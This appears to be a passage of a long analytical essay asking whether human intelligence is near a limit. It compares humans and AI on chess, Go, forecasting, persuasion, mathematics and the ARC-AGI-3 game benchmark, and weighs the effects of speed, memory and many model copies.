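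He also asks why arguments for a ceiling just above humans wouldn't have put one just above chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it didn't follow that humans would never reach the Moon. This is a good objection to inferring a ceiling from what the smartest people have achieved. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, because their claim is about tasks where luck decides much of the outcome, and intelligence can't raise anyone's odds of predicting a fair coin toss above 50%.

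The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, that he had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing, but then read data collected by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. In Go, a program with an 11-stone head start beat an 11-year-old in 1997, and programs took another 19 years to beat the champion Lee Sedol. If the human range were tiny, programs should have crossed it much faster.

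Alexander considers several explanations:

- Harmful mutations make some people much worse than others. Breaking a random part of a machine can easily make it worse, but this tells an engineer little about how hard the machine is to improve.
- Brains didn't evolve to play chess. Alexander imagines a child whose powerful computer can only run the building game Minecraft, so she has to make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Bad chess players may be using their brains about as inefficiently.
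- Machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance falls within the human range for a long time.
- Humans really are far beyond other animals. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200.

Alexander thinks the last explanation fits the data very well, but finds it hard to believe. He also gives figures for brain size adjusted for body size of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if measured by subtraction (5 compared with 2), but smaller if measured by division (3 times compared with 5 times). Without a standard unit, it is hard to compare two AI models and even harder to compare Einstein with a mouse.

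The width of the range of human ability doesn't determine how far ability can extend beyond it. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human player, even though they may have taken fifty years to cross the human range.

### Constraints that apply only to brains

The technology writer Kevin Kelly has asked why humans couldn't be the limit of intelligence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gave a possible reason, which is that improving one mental ability usually makes another worse. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to both. It agrees that no agent can be best at everything, but argues that human brains make many compromises that a machine wouldn't have to.

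A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of its brain. A larger brain would also need more energy, produce more heat and have longer connections between its parts. Smaller neurons would shorten the connections, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Evolution also selected people for having children, which in a social species may depend as much on being likeable as on being right.

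Hoel's evidence for trade-offs includes savants, people with one extraordinary ability and serious difficulties elsewhere. The blogger replies that most people's mental abilities are positively correlated, the opposite of what one would expect from Hoel's theory. This is a fairly strong argument against the idea that better memory must mean worse reasoning, but a weaker one against the idea that all abilities reach a common limit at about the same point, because abilities could be positively correlated below such a limit.

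Sotala lists similar constraints on brains and sees no obvious reason why the gains from more intelligence should start to diminish at exactly the level our biology allows. The width of the human pelvis, for example, limits brain size, and it would be a coincidence if that limit produced a brain nearly ideal for physics. But many of these constraints are limits on resources, such as the brain's size, energy and wiring. Chollet could accept that a machine without them would outperform people and still maintain that people make nearly the best use of each piece of information.

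Sotala also cites a decades-long study of more than 5,000 young people in the top 1% for ability. In the lowest quarter of that group, 3.8% later earned a patent, compared with 7.5% in the highest quarter and 19% among people whose ability was about one in 10,000. The figure for the general population is 1%. The chance of getting tenure at a leading American university also rose, from 0.4% in the lowest quarter to 3% in the highest.

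These figures show that greater ability continues to bring benefits throughout the human range. But they probably exaggerate how much better the most able people think, because tenure and patents go to whoever comes first. A runner who is 1% faster than everyone else may win every race. The study also can't show what would happen above the human range, because there was nobody there to study.

### Is the task unpredictable, or do people lack feedback?

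Research on human experts can help separate tasks with little room for improvement from tasks that people merely do badly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala reviews, concluded that experts develop reliable intuitions only if the available cues have a stable relationship with what happens next, and if they get enough practice and quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein think these relationships are fairly stable in firefighting and medicine, but almost absent for the prices of individual shares and long-term political events.

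Another psychologist, James Shanteau, listed occupations by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters do well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do badly. A weather forecaster makes the same sort of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never learn the answer.

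An analyst's poor record therefore has at least two possible causes. The events may be unpredictable, in which case a machine will do no better with the same information. Or the events may be predictable, but the analyst has had no chance to learn to predict them. A machine that studied thousands of old cases could then do much better, mostly because it had more experience. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the first cause being the main one, and poor human performance alone doesn't establish that.

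What counts as unpredictable can also change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory. More recently, a computer program used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. The friends presumably knew far more about them than their likes showed, so this example is more likely than most to reflect a better way of turning information into predictions. But the program had also learned from the records of many other users, which the friends hadn't seen.

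Klein found that people who imagine how a situation will develop usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps. Sotala infers that an AI with a larger working memory could make better predictions by considering more causes and steps. But the extra causes may not help much. A professor in one of Klein's cases predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms, using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His main mistake was assuming that the government would close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised.

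### A game with a known best strategy

Herbranson and Schroeder compared students with pigeons in a repeated Monty Hall game. By the end, the students were winning about 57% of rounds. Guessing whether to switch wins 50% and always switching wins 67%, so the students had achieved only about 40% of the possible improvement over guessing.

The students had 200 rounds, which was enough data to do better. Suppose a learner knows that one option wins two times in three, but not which. Each time switching would have won, the odds that it is the better option double, and each time it would have lost, they halve. Switching wins two rounds in three on average, so on net the odds double about once every three rounds. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes between six and seven net doublings, or about 20 rounds.

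A learner who didn't know the possible odds would need more than 20 rounds, but 200 would still be plenty. This gap is in conversion, since a better player would need no more information than the students had. It can also change, because students switched at higher rates in a later version of the game with simpler instructions. Some of the gap may not have been a mistake, as someone who suspects that the odds might change has a reason to keep trying both options.

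People also fall short in the opposite direction, for example by collecting too much evidence before judging which way a cloud of dots is moving.

### Chess and Go

Magnus Carlsen reached his highest chess rating, 2882, in 2014. The strongest chess engines have ratings above 3500 on the lists for computer programs. The two scales are only roughly comparable, because the engines get their ratings by playing each other. If the scales were fully comparable, the gap of more than 600 points would mean that an engine could expect to score about 97% against him.

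In Go, the gap between programs and humans opened quickly. According to a reader's comment on Alexander's post, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Ke Jie had also won 50 games in a row against top professionals. If its chance of winning each game had been below 94%, it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of that streak. A 94% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 480 points on a chess-style rating scale, so the gap was probably at least that large.

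Yudkowsky argues against the idea that human achievement shows where the limit is. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which overtook all human knowledge of Go in three days. He points out that no human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and gone on to beat the masters.

This is strong evidence that Go left a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that the program learned more from each game than people do. The program played far more games in those three days than anyone could in a lifetime. By Chollet's standard, a person who becomes a strong amateur after a few hundred games could still be the more efficient learner. Later Go programs did use computation more efficiently. Other commenters on Alexander's post say that an early version ran on about 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics processors, while the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine. They also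 say that training became roughly nine times cheaper, a figure they attribute to Demis Hassabis, the head of the company that built AlphaGo.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with teams as well as individuals, but adding people may not help much in chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their thinking very inefficiently. But it was only one game, and a team might do much better at a task that its members can divide among themselves.

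### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is one such task. The largest set of human results that Sotala discusses comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the European Union. The organisers called the best participants superforecasters.

They used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. In the version Sotala reports, a perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always saying 50% gets 0.5. If an event has a true probability of q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

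$$2q(1-q) + 2(p-q)^2$$

The first part is irreducible, because even a forecaster who knows the true probability would still have it. The second is the forecaster's own error. For an event with a true probability of 75%, the irreducible part is 0.375, and a forecaster who says 90% adds only 0.045. An ideal forecaster would therefore score only slightly better than this one, who is badly overconfident.

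At the end of the first year, superforecasters had a score of 0.25 and other participants had 0.37. At the end of the second, the superforecasters had 0.07. Different questions may account for some of that improvement, but its size suggests that the superforecasters' remaining error in the first year was not all bad luck.

The score of 0.07 also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. On those questions, superforecasters had already closed 86% of the gap between guessing and perfection, and no machine could have improved on them by more than 0.07. It is unclear how much of that 0.07 was their own error. If 0.03 was irreducible, the other 0.04 equals the penalty for missing every true probability by 14 percentage points. An error of that size could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure a ship or evacuate an embassy.

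Several of the project's findings are about conversion, because the participants had access to much the same public information. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than other participants were 100 days before it. Working in a team improved scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year. Superforecasters also reportedly did about 30% better than professional intelligence analysts who could read secret material. If so, they more than made up for having less information by using it better. Sotala advises caution because the claim comes from an unnamed participant quoted in a newspaper column, and the intelligence agencies have never confirmed it.

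These results show that most people are well short of the limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to specify trained forecasters. They are less sure how much to allow for poor calibration, which means that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen more or less often than that. A generous allowance would make their prediction much harder to refute. An ideal forecaster would have no calibration errors, so a machine that beat people only by being better calibrated would be making better use of the same information.

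*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. That claim is partly a prediction itself. To disprove the forecasting prediction, AI would have to beat trained human teams by a meaningful margin on the same questions.

A single contest would rarely be enough. Suppose the difference between an AI's score and a team's typically varies by 0.2 from one question to the next. Over 50 questions, the average difference would be uncertain by about 0.03, so a lead of that size could easily be luck. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 would take 400 questions.

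The timing of forecasts matters too. If a team updates its forecasts once a week and an AI updates every day, the team's forecasts will be about three days older on average. The AI could win just because it had read more recent news. Daily updates might be very useful, but they would be a resource advantage. A test of conversion would give both sides the same information and collect their forecasts at the same time.

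### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most tests of AI persuasion require too little of the people being persuaded. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any pressure, so persuading them to donate is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

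The June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., UK AI Security Institute and University of Oxford) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that donating is not acting against one's own self-interest, so the result doesn't contradict their prediction as worded. But it counts against the broader idea behind the prediction. If professionals had been near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, nothing could have been almost three times as effective. Anyone who thinks people are near the limit when the stakes are higher needs a reason why that case is different. One possible reason is that people guard their important interests much more carefully than small sums of money, which would limit what any persuader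 could achieve.

The margin doesn't show where the AI's advantage comes from. It could come from recalling more facts than a canvasser, or from never getting tired or annoyed. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned limited patience as a human weakness that a comparison might need to allow for. The advantage could also come from better conversion, which would mean learning more about the listener from the same few remarks.

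### Mathematics

Some of the largest recent gains have been in mathematics. Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that AI solved an important problem in quantum cryptography around the same time. Smith also reports that problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are now almost easy for the best models.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Mathematicians calculate a map's Jacobian determinant from the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²) reverses the original. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is a constant other than zero has a polynomial map that reverses it.

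An explicit counterexample would be easy to verify, even if it was hard to find. Anyone with algebra software could confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means the map can't be reversed. Smith adds that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. That suggests mathematicians take the result seriously, but it doesn't verify the result.

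A claimed proof is harder to check because experts have to read every step or someone has to translate it into a form that a computer can verify. Until then, it may contain a mistake. Smith's remarks about cryptography and the Erdős problems are a brief summary in an essay about economics, so they are weaker evidence than a checked proof.

If the results are correct, people were well below the limit in these areas. As in Go, they already had the data they needed, because the axioms and definitions determine the answer. The AI may have searched through more possibilities, remembered more of the literature or been better at judging which steps were worth trying. Sotala expected that last ability to matter most, since theorem-proving programs could already identify valid steps but not promising ones. Better judgment would let the AI use computation more efficiently, rather than just use more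 of it, as a longer search would.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, explains why mathematics and programming might be exceptions. People can check the answers, and the known facts are a good guide to what lies between them. He thinks most of what matters depends instead on complex systems, where a better reasoner still has to collect new facts. But much practical work involves both kinds of problem. Designing a drug, for example, requires predicting how molecules fit together, which may leave a lot of room for better thinking, and finding out what the drug does in patients, which takes a trial.

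## Would synthetic intelligences be better in different ways?

Machines could greatly outperform people without using information any better, if they had large enough advantages of other kinds. In his posts, Chollet named processing speed, working memory and recall, and said that tools can give people most of these.

The psychologist Tom Griffiths argued in 2020 that much of human intelligence is a response to limits on time, computation and communication. People live for only decades, so they have to learn from little data. A brain can do only so much computing, so people have to choose what to think about. They can't copy their thoughts into someone else's head, so they need language and teaching. Machines face weaker or different limits, which is a reason to expect their strengths to differ from ours.

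### Words

Suppose a child hears 15,000 words a day, or about 55 million by the age of ten. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, and a model trained on ten trillion gets about 180,000 times as many as the child. Judged by words alone, the child is by far the more efficient learner.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model. The child also sees and touches the things people talk about, and has a brain that evolution has prepared for learning a language. The model starts with much less and learns organic chemistry and tax law as well as grammar, so many of the words it was trained on were about things no ten-year-old knows. A fairer test would measure how few words a model needs to match a ten-year-old at what ten-year-olds can do.

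### Moves in an unfamiliar game

Agents also gain experience by trying something and seeing what happens. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test of this kind of learning, made up of 135 simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, treats intelligence as efficiency and measures it by how many moves a player needs the first time it plays a game, without counting any thinking between moves.

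If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline for each level is the number of moves taken by the middle performer among the people who completed it. An AI that needs twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game has five times the weight of the first.

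An AI that beats the baseline gets a little extra credit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum score for a level at 115%. (The formula in the paper limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%.) But the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%, so the extra credit can only make up for weaker levels. With 115% on each of the first four levels, an AI could take almost 20% more moves than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game.

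These are the best-known results under ARC Prize's standard conditions:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scoring rules were slightly stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players and no level could score above 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25% at that time. The rule change is far too small to explain the rise in scores since then.

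A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

*momom2's Shortform* objects that the test prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. That is true of the total score, but ARC Prize also compared the number of moves. With the OpenAI features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games.

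Astra's lead over a typical person may be even larger than these figures suggest, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck there. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two people completed each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end. Two of the games were each completed by only two of the 12 or 14 people who tried them.

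On the other hand, the people had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them for the session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and a session lasted only 90 minutes. Someone in that position may do better to press a few keys and see what happens than to sit and think. They may therefore have made extra moves because they were in a hurry, not because they needed more experience to understand the game.

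The models may also have practised. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. OpenAI released Astra later still, so it could have trained that model on similar puzzles too. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have made its extra moves before the test, and Chollet's formula would count what it learned from them as a prior.

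If Astra's advantage doesn't come mainly from practice, typical people take about twice as many moves as necessary on these games, so it would be hard to argue that they play close to the optimality bound. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that its result applies to messier situations.

### Energy and money

The brain uses very little energy. ARC Prize assumes that the brain runs on 20 watts and that a person attempts nine games in 90 minutes, which comes to about 0.003 kilowatt-hours per game. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy for a game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

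Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. Most of that probably didn't pay for electricity. But even if only 1% did, at the same price per kilowatt-hour, Astra would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, more than 5,000 times as much as the brain. This comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model and the energy a person needs to grow up.

Hiring people costs more than the electricity they use. ARC Prize would pay about $35 for each game a person completed, given $115 per session, the $5 bonuses and a 42% success rate. Astra therefore cost about ten times as much as a person. The real gap is probably smaller, because Astra played harder games than the public ones used to calculate the 42% rate.

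A different test can reverse the ranking by price. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles without moves, GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that people received $5 per puzzle, plus a fee of $115 to $150 for turning up.

Extra thinking can also save money. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% for $38,166 on a low reasoning setting and 62.7% for $26,098 on the highest. This is probably because a model that works out the rules early wastes fewer moves, and each move costs money. On the easy questions in earlier sections, thinking longer only made the answers more expensive.

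### A notebook or a better memory?

Towell objects that a person with a notebook can still relate only about seven items at a time, and offers protein structure as an example. A protein is a chain of smaller units that folds into a particular shape. The shape depends on how the units affect one another, and each effect depends on where the other units are. Towell argues that nobody can solve this problem by splitting it into groups of seven units. People worked on it for decades, with supercomputers, before the AI program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes.

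But a mind can sometimes grasp a pattern that spans 500 items without holding all 500 at once. Suppose a light comes on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. Knowing the positions of any 499 switches doesn't help you predict the light; you need all 500. But a person can work out whether the light is on by walking along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.

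A person with very little working memory, unlimited paper and enough time can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Alan Turing based his model of computation on a clerk working this way. Finding the right calculation is harder than carrying it out, and a larger working memory may well help with finding it. Someone who didn't know the rule for the light could study a list of examples for a very long time without working it out.

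AlphaFold had advantages besides any wider view of the problem. It learned from a large collection of protein shapes that scientists had measured in the laboratory, and its designers built it for this one task. The example shows that people with notebooks couldn't solve the problem in a reasonable time, but not that working memory was the reason.

Chollet could even cite AlphaFold as support for his view, because biologists now use it as a tool. Towell answers that they can't follow how the program reaches its predictions. They can check a predicted shape in the laboratory, but he worries about areas where nobody can check the answer independently.

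The two harnesses provide more direct evidence, because they change what a model can remember without changing the model. The standard harness gives Astra a notebook, and the other also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, with the software condensing it when it gets too long. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the notebook alone and 98.6% with the fuller memory. Among games it solved both ways, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the fuller memory, presumably because it didn't have to work the same things out again.

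OpenAI had seen something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the model completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under standard conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not come from the same games. Chollet considers memory features like these fair if the company didn't develop them for the test and offers them to all its customers.

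For these models at least, a scratch pad was a poor substitute for memory. This supports Towell's conclusion more than his explanation, because the fuller memory also stores more, and nobody has shown that it helps by letting the model relate more things at once. The models might also be bad at taking notes. Running the same experiment on people would be useful, but ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad.

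### Speed and recall

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A mind running a thousand times faster than a mathematician's would complete a year of the mathematician's continuous thought in less than nine hours.

Faster thinking would help much less when someone has to wait for results. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave those six years, so development would take 40% less time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related point about research as a whole, which is that predicting how fast technology will advance requires knowing how much research effort society can use at once, as well as how much it can produce.

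People get only some of the benefit of a tool's speed. Even if a computer does 90% of the thinking in a project instantly, the project goes only ten times faster, because a person still does the other 10% at the usual pace. A machine that also did the last 10% would not have this limit. Chollet's claim is therefore weakest where a person has to keep making decisions between the computer's steps.

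Anyone with a search engine can find more facts than the best memory could hold, but people look up only what they already suspect is relevant. Comparing every pair in a set of 1,000 papers would mean about half a million comparisons, which would take a researcher four working years at a minute each. The researcher will therefore try only a few promising pairs, and may miss a connection that a faster reader with all the papers in memory would find.

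### Communication

People communicate extremely slowly compared with machines. Neil Lawrence's *Living Together* gives these rough figures for a desktop computer of 2017 and a person:

| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10 billion | A billion billion |
| Bits communicated per second | 1 billion | 100 |
| Calculations per bit communicated | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

At these rates, the computer could pass on a gigabyte in 8 seconds, while the person would have to talk without a break for two and a half years.

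The figure for the brain's calculations is the least reliable in the table. It is based on the estimated calculation a computer would need to simulate a brain, and simulating a device can take far more calculation than the device itself does. But even if the figure were a million times too high, the ratio for people would still be enormous.

Much like Griffiths, Lawrence thinks this bottleneck shaped human intelligence. Because people can say so little, they put a lot of effort into modelling what others already know. In one of his examples, a man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. They know each other so well that when she hears the kettle, she realises he knows her mother has died, and she bursts into tears.

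Printing and the internet let one person reach millions, but they haven't made each reader take in words much faster. AI agents usually talk to each other in words too, but a developer can also copy everything one model has learned onto another machine, which isn't possible with people.

### A million copies

A language model learns less efficiently than a child, but it can be copied once it is trained, whereas each person has to hear the words for themselves. If a company runs a million copies of a model trained on ten trillion words, the training averages ten million words per copy, about as many as a child hears in two years.

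The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that copies of one model should also work together better than people do, because they understand each other's text and can all receive the same update. A reply points out that if a million copies each learn a different job, nobody knows how to combine what they have learned into one model of the same size that can do every job equally well.

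Bostrom calls a large group of lesser minds a "collective superintelligence" if the group vastly outperforms any mind or organisation that exists today. The best-known attempt at something like this involved about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI announced that the agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their combined work came to about 880,000 hours, or 440 working years.

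But the number of agents doesn't show how much each one contributed, as the futurist Ramez Naam argued in an October 2026 essay. To find out, someone would have to give the same problem to 1,000 agents and to 100. Naam accepts that more agents solve many separate problems faster, but he thinks they add much less when a single problem is too hard for any one of them.

Models of AI progress often assume otherwise. Naam describes one in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another in which doubling the research effort makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. These assumptions and two more pessimistic ones have very different consequences:

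| Effect of doubling the number of agents | Effect of having 100 times as many |
|---|---|
| Output rises 2.6 times | About 570 times the output |
| Output doubles | 100 times |
| Output rises 41% | 10 times |
| Output rises 7% | 1.6 times |

One of Naam's figures from OpenAI is close to the last row. Token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. But tokens aren't the same as agents, and the experiments may have become better or more ambitious.

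Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams of agents points to even weaker returns. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same amount, and the gains can also shrink until they stop. He says he has less experimental evidence than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result.

The gains from adding agents could stop when the only problems left are ones that none of them can solve. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems on a list, and no chance of solving the rest. On average, one agent will solve 5% of the list. If the agents' attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer, ten agents will solve 33%, 50 agents will solve nearly 50%, and a billion will solve no more than 50%. If copies of a model tend to try the same wrong approach, even the early gains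 will be smaller.

*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) questions the whole comparison with human groups, because groups can make their members behave either more or less intelligently. The simulated devices that jammed their shared channel did so because they reached the same conclusions at the same time.

On the other side, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics in that many results are within reach of anyone with enough ability and persistence. It also quotes METR's guess that AI has caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that guess is right, large amounts of AI labour are already useful, but the guess depends on data Anthropic hasn't published. Neither argument shows how much the last 9,000 of OpenAI's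 10,000 agents added.

### Specialists and generalists

Future machines may also be specialized for different tasks than people are. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that developers should stop aiming for a general intelligence modelled on people. They argue that human intelligence was never general. Evolution made people good at the tasks they needed for survival, and people don't notice how bad they are at most others, such as chess, which even Magnus Carlsen plays well only by human standards.

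Their main argument for specialised systems is that a system that spends all its capacity on one task should beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. Training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to it. AlphaFold is one of their examples, and they doubt it would be as good at predicting protein structures if it also had to fold laundry.

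Whether this is right depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of training to divide among ten tasks. Ten specialists would get 100 units each, and a single system would get 100 units of direct training on each task. If half the benefit of each unit also carried over to every other task, the single system would be as well prepared for each task as a specialist with 550 units. If each unit instead cancelled 5% of a unit of training on every other task, the single system would match a specialist with only 55.

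A general system can be the better use of money when tasks have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. Language models are a partial counterexample to their case for specialisation, since the same model can write software, answer questions about law and play an unfamiliar game. Goldfeder and colleagues can reply that some of these models send each question to a specialised part of the network, which makes them collections of specialists.

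They propose to judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks that matter, including useful tasks that no person can do. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view, but they reject his use of people as the standard of comparison. A developer who followed their advice would produce many machines, each far better than people in one area and useless in most others. No single machine would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, although the collection might be.

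### Can a difference in degree become a difference in kind?

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected to LeCun's view that human intelligence isn't general. They think the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. If so, machines could do nothing that people couldn't do in principle, and would be better only in degree. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain can learn anything computable, and reply that it would make little difference if it could, because nobody has unlimited time or memory.

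A calculation supports the reply. Suppose an AI program needs a trillion multiplications to make a prediction, which modern hardware can do in a second or so. A clerk who did one multiplication every ten seconds would need more than 300,000 years. The program would be no better at using information if both followed the same method, but only the program would ever produce a prediction.

Deadlines can have the same effect even when the differences are much smaller. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating by hand how the weather would change over six hours. His forecast was wrong, but even an accurate one would have been useless, because the calculation took far longer than the six hours it covered.

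Other tasks have no such threshold. A machine a million times faster than a child can still only draw at noughts and crosses if the child plays perfectly, and a million copies of a forecaster can't predict the next toss of a biased coin any better than one can. Whether having more resources amounts to a difference in kind therefore depends on the task, and on whether the agent with fewer resources can finish it in time.

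Bostrom also describes "quality superintelligence", meaning minds that are better without necessarily being faster or more numerous. Chollet's ball analogy leaves almost no room for that kind. But the experiments on memory suggest that quality is hard to separate from resources in practice. When Astra could remember its own reasoning, its score in unfamiliar games rose by more than half on a test that Chollet helped design to measure efficiency. Under Chollet's account of machine advantages, Astra had gained only a resource, but its score implied that it had become much more intelligent.
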